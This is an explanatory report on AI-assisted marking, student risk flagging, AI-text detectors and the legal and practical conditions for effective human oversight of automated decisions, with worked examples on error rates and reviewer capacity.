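The more a suggestion influences markers, the more its accuracy matters. On exams with fairly definite answers, AI marks can be very accurate. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) reports on a computer vision exam taken by 570 students. The best AI set-up was off by an average of 1.64 marks out of 35, while two human markers differed from each other by 2.61. But a short instruction to be a "strict grader" made 14 of 17 open models useless, with average errors of at least 8 marks. Two sentences about withholding credit caused these errors, and a lecturer might easily add similar ones.

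Human markers make mistakes too. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) reports that a review of 20 handwritten exams after marking led to corrections to seven of the AI's marks and eleven of the human marker's. After the corrections, the two differed by an average of 0.85 marks out of 20, and the AI was slightly more generous. Researchers in Passau compared GPT with trained markers on 300 macroeconomics answers without assuming that the human marks were correct. They concluded that AI would make a suitable second examiner, according to the German science news service idw.

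Essays are harder for AI to mark. University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* describes a 2026 test of three models on 761 psychology essays from three British universities. The models chose the same degree class as the human examiners for 63 per cent of the essays from Cambridge, 53 per cent from Nottingham and 35 per cent from Manchester Metropolitan. The researchers suspect that agreement was highest for Cambridge because its marks covered the narrowest range. The models also gave higher marks for length, wide vocabulary and complex sentences, and their marks were closer to the middle of the scale than the examiners' marks. Every model took several points off an essay that examiners gave 75 and added several points to one they gave 50.

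*Scoring Students' Critical Thinking at Scale* (2026), from the business school accreditor AACSB, found that in all five disciplines tested, AI agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another, or better. The raters chose among a few levels on a rubric, which leaves less room to differ than a mark out of 100.

The Cambridge team suggests using large gaps between AI and human marks to choose essays for another look. This is sensible, but departments first have to correct for the AI's tendency to give marks too close to the middle. Suppose an AI moves every mark a third of the way towards 60. An essay that deserves 75 and gets 75 from the examiner will get 70 from the AI, a gap of five points. An essay that deserves 60 but gets 64 from a tired examiner will have a gap of four. Rechecking only gaps of five or more would send the correct mark for review and miss the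 wrong one. A department can avoid this by working out the usual human mark for each AI mark and comparing the examiner's mark with that.

A university that adjusts AI marks to match human ones would have to do so for its own AI system. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that two models could correlate equally well with human scores and still differ by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Between 30 and 100 essays that people had already marked were enough to correct most of the error that adjustment could remove. Running the same model several times and averaging made its marks more stable but no more accurate.

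### Feedback after the mark

A university can use AI only to draft feedback, without showing markers an AI-generated mark. In a trial in autumn 2025, 11 teaching assistants on one course finished marking before the software showed them draft feedback, so the draft could not influence the mark. They could use the draft or ignore it. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026) reports that students received more feedback as a result. The drafts helped with writing feedback, which busy assistants often skip.

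*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), a randomised trial in a large undergraduate course, found that students revised their work better when their teaching assistants had access to AI suggestions. The teaching assistants said that they formed their own view first and that the suggestions helped them catch mistakes they had overlooked. One worried about missing a problem in a passage the AI had praised.

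Universities may not save time by using AI for marking if a person stays in charge. *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* (2026), from Jisc, the shared technology body for British colleges and universities, draws on a year-long pilot of AI marking and feedback at such institutions. According to Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds*, the pilot found that human oversight might use up the time saved, and that academics might be swayed by the AI's feedback instead of reviewing it critically.

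### Student support

Many universities use software to flag students who may fail or drop out, so that an adviser can contact them. A flag does nothing by itself. The number of students it keeps at university is roughly:

$$\text{students flagged} \times \text{share the adviser reaches} \times \text{change in their chance of staying}$$

If software flags 200 students, advisers reach 150 of them, and the contact raises each one's chance of staying by four percentage points, the university retains six more students on average. If advisers have nothing useful to offer, contact doesn't raise that chance, and flagging students more accurately won't improve retention.

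*Early warning systems for more effective student counselling in higher education* reports a randomised experiment at a large Dutch university in which an early warning system gave counsellors information about each student's risk. The system identified at-risk students accurately, but counselling with its help did not reduce dropout or improve grades.

In the largest trial, eleven American public universities randomly assigned low-income and first-generation students to their usual advising or to a programme called MAAPS, which added a dedicated adviser, regular degree planning and early alerts. Most of the dedicated advisers started with 150 students or fewer. Ithaka S+R's *MAAPS Advising Experiment* followed 10,037 students for six years, and 70 per cent of each group graduated. Arnold Ventures, which helped pay for the study, judged it well conducted.

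At Georgia State University, which had developed the programme, 68 per cent of students in MAAPS graduated, compared with 61 per cent of those not in it. The gain was concentrated among Black students, whose graduation rate was 15 points higher with the programme. Georgia State also ran the programme for six years, while the other universities stopped after three, so there are good reasons to think its result is real. But with 11 universities, two outcomes at each and a significance threshold of 0.10, chance would produce about two significant results. The trial found two, the gain at Georgia State and a five-point fall in the share of students at the University of California, Riverside who had graduated or were still enrolled.

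A smaller trial at Indiana University had more encouraging results. Rust and Motz (2026), in *Incorporating an LMS Learning Analytic into Proactive Advising*, describe a randomised experiment with 458 students in which advisers decided whom to contact using a simple score based on students' activity in the university's online course system. Average grades for the term rose by almost a third of a grade point, and students were more likely to return. The abstract reports an "80% higher likelihood" of returning, but Unizin, a university consortium that now offers the score to its members, describes the 80 per cent as an increase in the odds. If 80 per cent of students would have returned anyway, 80 per cent higher odds would raise that to 88 per cent, while an 80 per cent higher likelihood would raise it to 144 per cent, which is impossible.

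| Trial | What advisers had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Large Dutch university | Information about each student's risk | No improvement in dropout or grades |
| Eleven US universities | Alerts, degree plans and small caseloads | No change in graduation after six years |
| Georgia State alone | The same programme, for longer | Graduation up 7 points |
| Indiana University | Activity score and outreach | Higher grades, more students returning |

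The Indiana score used only assignments due, assignments submitted and active minutes online. An adviser who sees that a student has missed four deadlines knows what to talk about, which may be why the score helped where a general risk rating did not. Unizin reports that advisers had distrusted an earlier commercial system because they couldn't see how it worked. None of these trials compared advisers who had flags with advisers who had no flags but contacted the same number of students, so the contact may have mattered more than the flag.

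### What advisers know that the software does not

*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) tests whether Georgia State's advisers used information missing from the university's records. The researchers paired students with similar records and, in the data, swapped which of them had received a particular kind of help. If advisers had relied only on the records, the swap should not change how well the help predicted a student's later grades or enrolment. It did for five of the 20 kinds of help, and those five made up 67 per cent of everything the advisers did.

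The figure is closer to an upper limit than an estimate, because it counts every use of a kind of help that passed the test. Three of the five kinds predicted worse results, presumably because advisers offered them to struggling students. Others may have passed for reasons unrelated to the advisers' skill, since a student who asks for help with next term's timetable already intends to come back. The advisers' notes are more persuasive, because they record circumstances that a risk score probably could not have captured. One student had a health condition and needed classes close together, and another had no permanent place to live.

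### Errors that differ by group

Software can also wrongly flag students more often in some groups than in others. The American Educational Research Association's *Algorithms Used by Universities to Predict Student Success May Be Racially Biased* reports that models wrongly predicted failure for 19 per cent of Black and 21 per cent of Hispanic students, compared with 12 per cent of white and 6 per cent of Asian students. The models also tended to overestimate how well white and Asian students would do. According to Brookings, one cause is that entrance exam scores predict the performance of white and Asian students more accurately.

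When software flags students as at risk, the harm from its errors depends on how the university responds. If flagged students get a friendly call and free tutoring, the students who lose out are those wrongly predicted to succeed. If an adviser steers flagged students towards an easier degree, those flagged by mistake are harmed. Models can also differ in whether they overestimate or underestimate a group's risk. *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?* examined models for community colleges and found that they could lead to at-risk Black students receiving less support than white students at lower risk. A university therefore has to measure its own model's errors in light of the action it plans to take.

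### Misconduct

An AI-text detector is software that estimates from a text's wording whether a language model wrote it. A lecturer who sees a high score may refer the student to a misconduct panel, which decides whether the student cheated. A false alarm may therefore lead to a cheating accusation against a student who didn't use a language model.

Suppose students hand in 1,000 essays and AI wrote 100 of them. The detector catches 80 per cent of the AI-written essays and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others.

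| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Student-written | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 98 | 902 | 1,000 |

The share of flagged students who are innocent is

$$\frac{18}{80 + 18} \approx 18\%$$

A panel may misread a 2 per cent false alarm rate as meaning that a flagged student is 98 per cent certain to be guilty. The rate is the share of innocent students whom the software flags. The panel needs the share of flagged students who are innocent, which also depends on how common cheating is. If AI wrote 20 of 1,000 essays, a detector with this false alarm rate that caught 16 of them would also flag about 20 innocent students, so more than half of the flagged students would be innocent.

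False alarms also add up over a degree. A student who hands in 20 honest essays, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of a false alarm, has a 33 per cent chance of being flagged at least once. Some students face higher rates. Liang and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays from an English test for non-native speakers, and on average the detectors wrongly flagged 61 per cent. Those detectors are old, but a university should know the current rate for its own international students before any panel sees a detector score.

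Many panels decide on the balance of probabilities, so they find against a student if guilt is more likely than not. In the example, a flag alone would meet that standard, because 82 per cent of flagged students are guilty, but a panel that relied on flags alone would punish 18 innocent people. The panel needs a different kind of evidence, such as earlier drafts, the document's editing history or a conversation about the essay. A lecturer's impression that the essay "sounds like AI" adds less than it seems to, because the impression and the flag are both based on the wording. Counting both in full is the double counting that Amin and colleagues describe.

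Australia's ABC News reported in October 2025 that Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90 per cent of them related to AI. The university called the figures substantially overstated. Some students had to hand over notes and internet search histories to defend themselves. One nursing student waited six months for a decision while applying for jobs with results missing from the transcript.

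The university said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, including every case in which the detector was the only evidence. It stopped using the detector in March 2025. The share of referrals dismissed is not the detector's error rate, because a panel can clear a guilty student for lack of proof and punish an innocent one who kept no drafts. A university can estimate the rate of false alarms much better by running a detector on essays written before 2022, which could not have involved ChatGPT, although students' writing may have changed since then.

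## Making the required human check effective

Australian Catholic University dismissed every misconduct case in which a detector was the only evidence, which is the kind of correction a human check is supposed to provide. Many laws and policies now require a person to take part when software affects somebody's rights. They differ in what that person must do, and none guarantees that the person will catch the software's mistakes.

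### What the law requires of the person

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not normally let an organisation base a significant decision about a person "solely on automated processing" (reproduced in the EU Court of Justice's *OQ v Land Hessen*, 2023). Software may decide alone only if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. For contracts and consent, the article guarantees the right to human intervention and to contest the decision. Government agencies usually rely on a law, and the article requires only that the law set out "suitable measures" to protect people.

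The Court's judgment makes it harder for an organisation to escape the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having somebody sign each one. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but refused to disclose the weights behind it, arguing that it only provided information and lenders made the decisions. The lender couldn't fully explain the result either, because it didn't have the weights. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the law firm Bristows, adds that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes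 it.

An agency that buys a risk score from a supplier therefore can't rely on an official's signature if its decisions nearly always follow the score. The ruling is less certain to cover an agency that builds its own score, because the Court was closing a gap between two separate companies.

Article 22 may soon change. The European Commission proposed new wording in November 2025, as part of a wider package. Member states announced their position on the package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that negotiations with the other EU institutions come next, so the existing text still applies.

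Britain has already replaced its version of the GDPR's rules on automated decisions with those in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which took effect in February 2026. The new rules are more explicit than the GDPR about what counts as a human decision. A decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision results from profiling, meaning automated assessment of a person. But the new rules also allow more decisions without human involvement than the GDPR does. Software alone can make most significant decisions, provided that the organisation informs people and lets them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

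The EU's AI Act regulates systems rather than individual decisions. The uses it classes as high-risk include deciding who gets benefits, admitting and marking students, and assessing asylum claims. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, stop them and stay aware of automation bias. The Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

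These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and admissions, and gave public authorities until 2 August 2030 for systems already in service. It also softened a general duty to train staff, so that organisations must support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level.

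Article 14's only numerical requirement is that two competent people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it when software identifies somebody remotely from their face or other biometric data. The law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Technical standards could provide more detail, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management.

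*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act places too much responsibility for automation bias on developers and neglects design and working conditions as causes. A developer can warn a benefits officer about automation bias but can't give the officer more time per claim. *Toward a Standards Framework for Hybrid Intelligence Governance* (2026) argues more broadly that existing frameworks regulate the AI as a product and set no standard for the person and AI together.

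| Rule | When it applies | What it provides | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Software decides alone, or a lender draws strongly on its score | Human intervention and a right to contest, at least for contracts and consent | In force, with changes under negotiation |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A significant decision has no meaningful human involvement | Human intervention on request, and a right to contest | In force |
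| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The use is high-risk | Trained overseers who can override or stop the system | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | AI output is "a principal basis" for a significant decision | Impact assessment, trained staff and a way to appeal | Current policy |

### Homeland Security and the "principal basis" test

The April 2025 memorandum from the US Office of Management and Budget sets safeguards for federal agencies' "high-impact" AI, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive any of them. According to *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026), the safeguards apply only if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects rights or safety. An agency can therefore argue that human review takes a tool out of the high-impact category.

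The Department of Homeland Security has made that argument for several tools that the memorandum presumes to be high-impact, saying it didn't fully rely on their outputs when deciding or acting. One of the tools Froude criticises is a network of surveillance towers that alert border agents when they detect a person. The department explains in its public inventory that the AI "merely alerts to the presence of an item".

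Froude, an analyst at the legal organisation Democracy Forward writing in a personal capacity, replies that agents can't watch the entire border, so the towers' alerts determine where they go. Froude also argues that nobody can review an AI's output without being influenced by it. That is too strong, since people often disregard advice, as the doctors in the knee-scan study did. The point about the towers is harder to answer, because an agent who responds to an alert and finds a stray cow can correct the mistake, but no agent reviews the cases where a tower failed to send an alert.

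The department reasonably argues that detecting a person is not yet a decision about that person's rights. But it could provide much better evidence than the presence of an agent by counting how many patrols begin with an alert and how often agents decide not to respond to one. In the SCHUFA case, the equivalent facts about lenders' behaviour mattered more than who took the final step.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

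Ben Green (2021), a technology policy scholar now at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. The argument has six steps:

1. Laws and policies allow agencies to use algorithms for serious decisions on condition that people oversee them.
2. Oversight protects the public only if the overseers can recognise the algorithm's mistakes and correct them without adding too many of their own.
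3. The evidence indicates that people can't do this reliably. They accept wrong advice, reject right advice and may treat some groups worse than others as they do so.
4. The requirement therefore leaves many of the algorithm's faults in place.
5. It nevertheless reassures officials and the public, so agencies adopt flawed or controversial tools that they would otherwise struggle to justify.
6. When a tool does harm, the agency and the supplier can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

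Green concludes that the burden of proof should shift to the institution. An agency should first have to show that an algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the kind of oversight it proposes. The public should then have a chance to review the agency's justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval.

Green discusses a wrongful arrest in Detroit that illustrates the last step. In January 2020, police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after face recognition software wrongly matched a photograph of him to a shop's security video. The police had a written warning that such a match was only a lead, not grounds for an arrest. Detroit's police chief later blamed sloppy investigative work, which was partly fair because detectives had done little to test the match. But the warning also made it easy to blame only the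 detectives.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) had already named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the system's reputation. Elish cites the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but the operators believed it was closed because of a light on the control panel, which showed only that the equipment had received the signal to close. Much of the blame still fell on the operators.

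Elish's account suggests that before an agency holds a caseworker responsible for a bad decision, it should ask whether the caseworker had enough information, time and authority to prevent it. If not, naming the caseworker as the responsible human misdescribes who controlled the outcome.

### Replies to Green

The third step is an empirical claim, and some field evidence goes against it. Green acknowledges that Allegheny County's caseworkers overrode many mistaken scores, and the later trial by Grimon and Mills found that teams with a score made choices that led to less harm to children. But most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied made worse choices than the score would have produced. The evidence doesn't support the view that people can never oversee an algorithm, but it also gives an agency no reason to assume that its own staff can. That second point is enough to support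 Green's conclusion about the burden of proof.

Another reply is that human involvement has purposes besides catching errors. The introductory text of the GDPR lists the right to human intervention alongside the rights to give one's own point of view, receive an explanation and challenge the decision. An official who hears an appeal is also better placed than one who approves a stream of recommendations, because the appeal adds the affected person's account and a specific complaint to examine. Most of Green's evidence concerns people reviewing an algorithm's advice before a decision, so it is less relevant to appeals. But appeals help only those who make them, and an official who doesn't know why the software produced a score can't explain it.

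The fifth step is difficult to test because nobody can observe which tools agencies would have adopted without an oversight rule. The Homeland Security dispute is at least consistent with that step. Green's alternative also has drawbacks, since a public vote can reject a useful tool or approve a bad one. Amsterdam's council went through a similar process when it ended Smart Check.

### What people did and did not do in Robodebt

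Australia's Robodebt scheme (2015 to 2019) used simple arithmetic instead of AI, but it is a well-documented example of an agency weakening one human check and ignoring another. It was meant to recover benefits from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. Officials had previously asked employers for pay records when tax and benefits data disagreed. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the scheme shifted that work to the recipients. If a recipient didn't supply the details, the software could divide a year's income evenly across 26 fortnights and calculate a debt from the result.

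Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and truthfully reported no income while on benefits. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over the whole year:

$$\frac{13 \times 2{,}000}{26} = 1{,}000 \text{ dollars a fortnight}$$

The person now appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. An official who looked at the payslips would have seen the mistake at once, but the scheme saved money by not having officials collect them.

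The appeals system caught the fault in 2017, when Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefits appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department neither appealed against these rulings nor changed the scheme. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other recipients had little chance of learning about the rulings. The government kept relying on averaging alone until November 2019. The judge who approved a settlement in 2021 put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. Carney had the knowledge and authority to correct individual cases, but nobody with power over the scheme acted on his corrections.

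### What two reviewers can do in a day

Even a well-intentioned agency can set up a human check that achieves almost nothing. Suppose an AI makes 400 recommendations a day, split between two reviewers who each have six hours to check their share, or 1.8 minutes per case. If 5 per cent of the recommendations are wrong, there are 20 wrong ones and 380 sound ones. If the reviewers catch 40 per cent of the wrong ones and mistakenly overturn 2 per cent of the sound ones, they fix 8 errors and add about 8 new ones.

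For $N$ recommendations, an AI error rate $e$, a catch rate $c$ and a rate $f$ of wrongly overturning sound recommendations, the daily reduction in errors is

$$N\big[\,e\,c - (1-e)\,f\,\big] = 400\,[\,0.05 \times 0.40 - 0.95 \times 0.02\,] = 0.4$$

At that rate, the agency spends 30 hours of staff time for each error it removes. The check reduces errors only if $c/f$ exceeds $(1-e)/e$, which is 19 when the AI is wrong 5 per cent of the time and 49 when it is wrong 2 per cent of the time. Reviewers therefore have to be more discerning when the AI is more accurate. The table compares the first case with two others. All the rates are invented.

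| | All 400 cases, AI wrong in 5% | All 400 cases, AI wrong in 2% | 100 selected cases, AI wrong in 5% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per case | 1.8 | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| Errors before review | 20 | 8 | 20 |
| Errors fixed | 8 | 3.2 | 10.5 |
| Errors added | 7.6 | 7.8 | 1.7 |
| Errors after review | 19.6 | 12.6 | 11.2 |

In the last column, the agency finds a way to select 100 cases that contain 15 of the 20 errors, and the extra time raises the catch rate to 70 per cent. This works much better, though nobody sees the other five errors unless the reviewers also check a random sample of the remaining cases. The agency can also reduce the harm from mistaken overrides by sending every overturned recommendation to a second person, which would add about 16 readings a day in the first case.

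Green has similarly said that the people who oversee automated decisions at Google "are on a tight schedule" (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, reports that Rudolf Rojas, who leads IT security work at the US Department of Agriculture, said in October 2026 that because of staff shortages the department no longer had the resources to keep a human in the loop, meaning a person who must act before an AI output takes effect. He was talking about AI agents for IT and security, not decisions about farmers or benefits, and would let them run unattended only with minimal privileges, sound risk management and continuous monitoring of the networks and tools. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping humans in the loop and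 said that people remain responsible for the consequences of the tasks they hand over to AI.

Rojas's position is at least more candid than describing two people's review of 400 cases as oversight. Tight limits on an agent may also be a reasonable substitute for human review when its actions are easy to undo, such as temporarily disconnecting a laptop. They are a poor substitute when software refuses somebody's rent support, because the person may lose their home before anyone reverses the decision. An agency without enough reviewers for such cases could let the software approve claims but leave every refusal to officials, much as Canada does with visitor visas. It could also use the software for fewer decisions.

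### Conditions for a real check

The privacy association IAPP reports that organisations often point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. A chart shows who is responsible, but not whether that person can do the job. That depends on authority, information, time, training, feedback and the consequences of disagreeing.

Reviewers with real authority can reject a recommendation as easily as they can accept it. In Allegheny County, a caseworker who wants to close a report that the software rates as high-risk needs a supervisor's approval. The county may have good reasons for this, since missing a child in danger is usually the worse error. But the extra step favours the software's rating, so the county shouldn't count it as a check on the software.

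Of the conditions for an effective human check, giving the reviewer information that the AI lacks has the best support from field trials, but agencies often fail to do this. In *Xenophobic Machines*, Amnesty International (2021) examined the risk model behind the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Officials had to review the applications with the highest risk scores but were not told why the model had scored them so highly, so they couldn't question the reason for a score or look for a fact that would disprove it. A useful reviewer needs to know what the score is based on and to have a separate source of information, such as a call to the applicant.

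Before deciding on staffing, an agency can time careful reviews of a sample of files to find out how long its reviewers need. If a proper review takes ten minutes, 400 cases need about 11 reviewers working six hours each. If the budget covers only two reviewers, the agency knows before the launch that it has to review fewer cases.

Training should cover the particular tool's mistakes, because a general warning about automation bias gives reviewers nothing specific to look for. In the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, people did better at identifying birds when they knew which kinds of picture the AI tended to get wrong. If reviewers practice on closed cases, those cases should include some of the AI's known errors.

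Once the software is in use, the agency has to tell reviewers which of their decisions were later reversed on appeal and which overrides turned out to be right. It also has to send this information to whoever can change or stop the software, a step that failed in Robodebt.

Finally, overriding a recommendation should not be riskier or more work for the reviewer than accepting it. Officials can blame the software if they follow a wrong recommendation, but not if they override a right one. Many agencies would make this worse by requiring written reasons only for overrides, because a busy reviewer can then avoid the extra work by agreeing. An agency can instead ask for reasons in a random sample of all decisions and judge reviewers on whether they handled the evidence sensibly. It should not set a target for the number of overrides, since reviewers could meet it by rejecting sound recommendations.

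## Monitoring results and skills after launch

An agency has to count overrides, but it should not set a target for them. A trial tests an arrangement with one version of the software, one mix of cases and one group of staff, and any of these can change within months of launch.

### Why a successful arrangement can stop working

The supplier may update the model, which then makes different mistakes from the ones staff learned to look for. The cases may also change. In a recession, a benefits office hears from people who have never claimed before, and a tool that did well on last year's claims may do worse on theirs. Staff may come to accept nearly everything the software proposes, or they may lose interest in it, as Virginia's judges seem to have done with their sentencing score. Officials who rarely decide without the software may get worse at doing so, which makes them less able to catch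 its mistakes. The AI may also improve so much that overriding it does more harm than good.

Forecasting shows how quickly AI can catch up with experts. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, holds tournaments in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of ten leading AI bots answer the same questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. The professionals led by 17.7 points per question in the first quarter of 2025 and by 20.0 in the second. Their lead shrank to 1.25 points in the January to April 2026 tournament. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a lead of 0.26 points for the summer, which is not statistically significant ($p = 0.935$).

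Metaculus did not test professionals working with bots, so these results can't show when a pair would have done worse than the AI alone. In early 2026 the professionals still did better on 64 per cent of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. A forecaster who knew when to trust the bots might have beaten both teams. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points per question in the summer, so an agency can't assume that its own product has caught up because the best ones have. But if an agency tested its arrangement in mid-2025, found that its experts were clearly better than the AI and never checked again, it could have been relying on an outdated result within a year.

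Universities and agencies need to retest their staff after launch, as well as their software. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with people who have outstanding forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. An agency makes the same mistake if it compares this year's software with its staff's performance before launch.

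### What to measure

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides that proved right and overrides that proved wrong | Whether officials improve on the AI | Some outcomes never become known |
| Minutes per case | Rushed or skipped checks | Practice also makes people faster |
| Accuracy on test cases with known answers | A change in the model or in how well officials check it | Officials who recognise a test may take more care |
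| Decisions made without the AI | Fading skill, or an AI that now beats the pair | Officials may try less hard if they know advice will follow |
| Appeals upheld | Mistakes that hurt the people affected | Many people don't appeal, and hardly anyone appeals against a mistaken approval |
| Each measure by group | Harm that the averages hide | Figures for small groups vary a lot by chance |

Selective labels can distort both of the override counts, for example when a caseworker closes a report that the AI recommended investigating.

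An agency can measure how well officials decide without AI by having them record a judgement on a random sample of live cases before they see the AI's answer. Once the outcomes are known, the agency can compare the official's initial judgement, the AI's answer and the final decision on each case. This doesn't disadvantage the people affected, because the official still sees the AI's answer before making the final decision.

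The agency can use closed files as test cases with known answers. Before each update, it can run the old and new versions on the same files and look for new kinds of error. It can also show officials some files with a wrong recommendation attached and count how many they correct.

### Reading a falling override rate

Suppose officials override 100 of the 1,000 recommendations an AI makes each month, and a year later they override only 50. The model may have improved, or the officials may be checking less carefully. The invented figures below illustrate each explanation.

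| Per month | At launch | Later, with a better model | Later, with less scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Overrides | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Overrides that proved right | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 20 of 900 | 10 of 950 | 60 of 950 |
| Share of AI errors caught | 80% | 80% | 40% |

The agency can't tell the two explanations apart by counting overrides. The share of overrides that proved right doesn't help either, because it was 80 per cent in every column. Time per case may fall under either explanation, since accepting a recommendation is usually quicker than overriding it.

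The agency can tell whether the model has improved or scrutiny has slipped by rechecking cases in which officials accepted the AI's recommendation. A second official could decide 200 of these cases again without seeing the AI's answer. Assuming that official makes no mistakes, the agency would find about 2 errors if the model has improved and about 13 if scrutiny has slipped. The agency can also use the test files with wrong recommendations attached. Officials who are as careful as before should still correct about 80 per cent of those recommendations.

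### Skill that people lose or stop using

Officials may do badly without AI for several reasons. An experienced caseworker who has relied on summaries for years may have lost the skill of finding the decisive page in a file, and would then need practice. A new caseworker who has always had summaries may never have learned it, and would then need teaching. Another may still have the skill but not use it while the software is there, and should recover quickly when the software is gone.

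The best-known evidence of fading skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had begun using such software routinely, and compared only examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

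The study did not randomise the introduction of AI, so the season, a change in the patients or an existing trend could explain some or all of the fall. It also cannot show whether the doctors had lost skill or were just searching less thoroughly. The researchers' conclusion, quoted by HMP Global Learning Network, suggests a "negative effect on endoscopist behaviour", which is consistent with either explanation.

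A Norwegian trial tested how well doctors find polyps after they stop using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
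|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI than before it, although the data are also compatible with a fall of about five points in either group. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they did their unaided examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. They suggest that the Polish fall may be temporary. If so, it looks more like a habit of searching less than a lost ability. An eye-tracking study they cite fits that explanation, because doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when AI was on.

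But the Norwegian result has other possible explanations. The experienced doctors did no better with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase than in the first. The trial had no similar group that trained without AI, so it can't show whether they learned less than they otherwise would have. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues has the same weakness. It found no decline in unaided detection, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls "a reassuring signal", but growing experience could have hidden a loss of skill.

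Some experimental evidence indicates that people try less hard when AI is available. When Marcoccia and colleagues paid people for right answers, those who had access to misleading AI advice recovered part of their lost accuracy, so some of the loss must have come from a lack of effort. Surveys are weaker evidence. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, notes that one survey of knowledge workers linked their confidence in generative AI to how much critical thinking they reported, but the survey can't establish that AI caused a decline.

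### Learning with the help withdrawn

Researchers can find out whether people acquire a skill while using AI by later testing them without it. Most experiments of this kind involve students. In the AI Hub for Education's review *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (November 2026), Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford identified 52 papers with strong evidence of cause and effect in a repository of 1,686. Many of the papers concern university students, despite the review's title.

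Students tended to learn more when they used AI to understand material than when they used it to produce work, though neither use helped consistently. In one trial, 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar technical topic and wrote an essay, with either AI or traditional resources. Those with AI knew more about the topic immediately afterwards and a week later. But students who had mainly used AI to draft the essay lost their writing advantage when they wrote another essay without it. The students chose how to use the AI, so this last comparison doesn't prove that drafting caused the difference.

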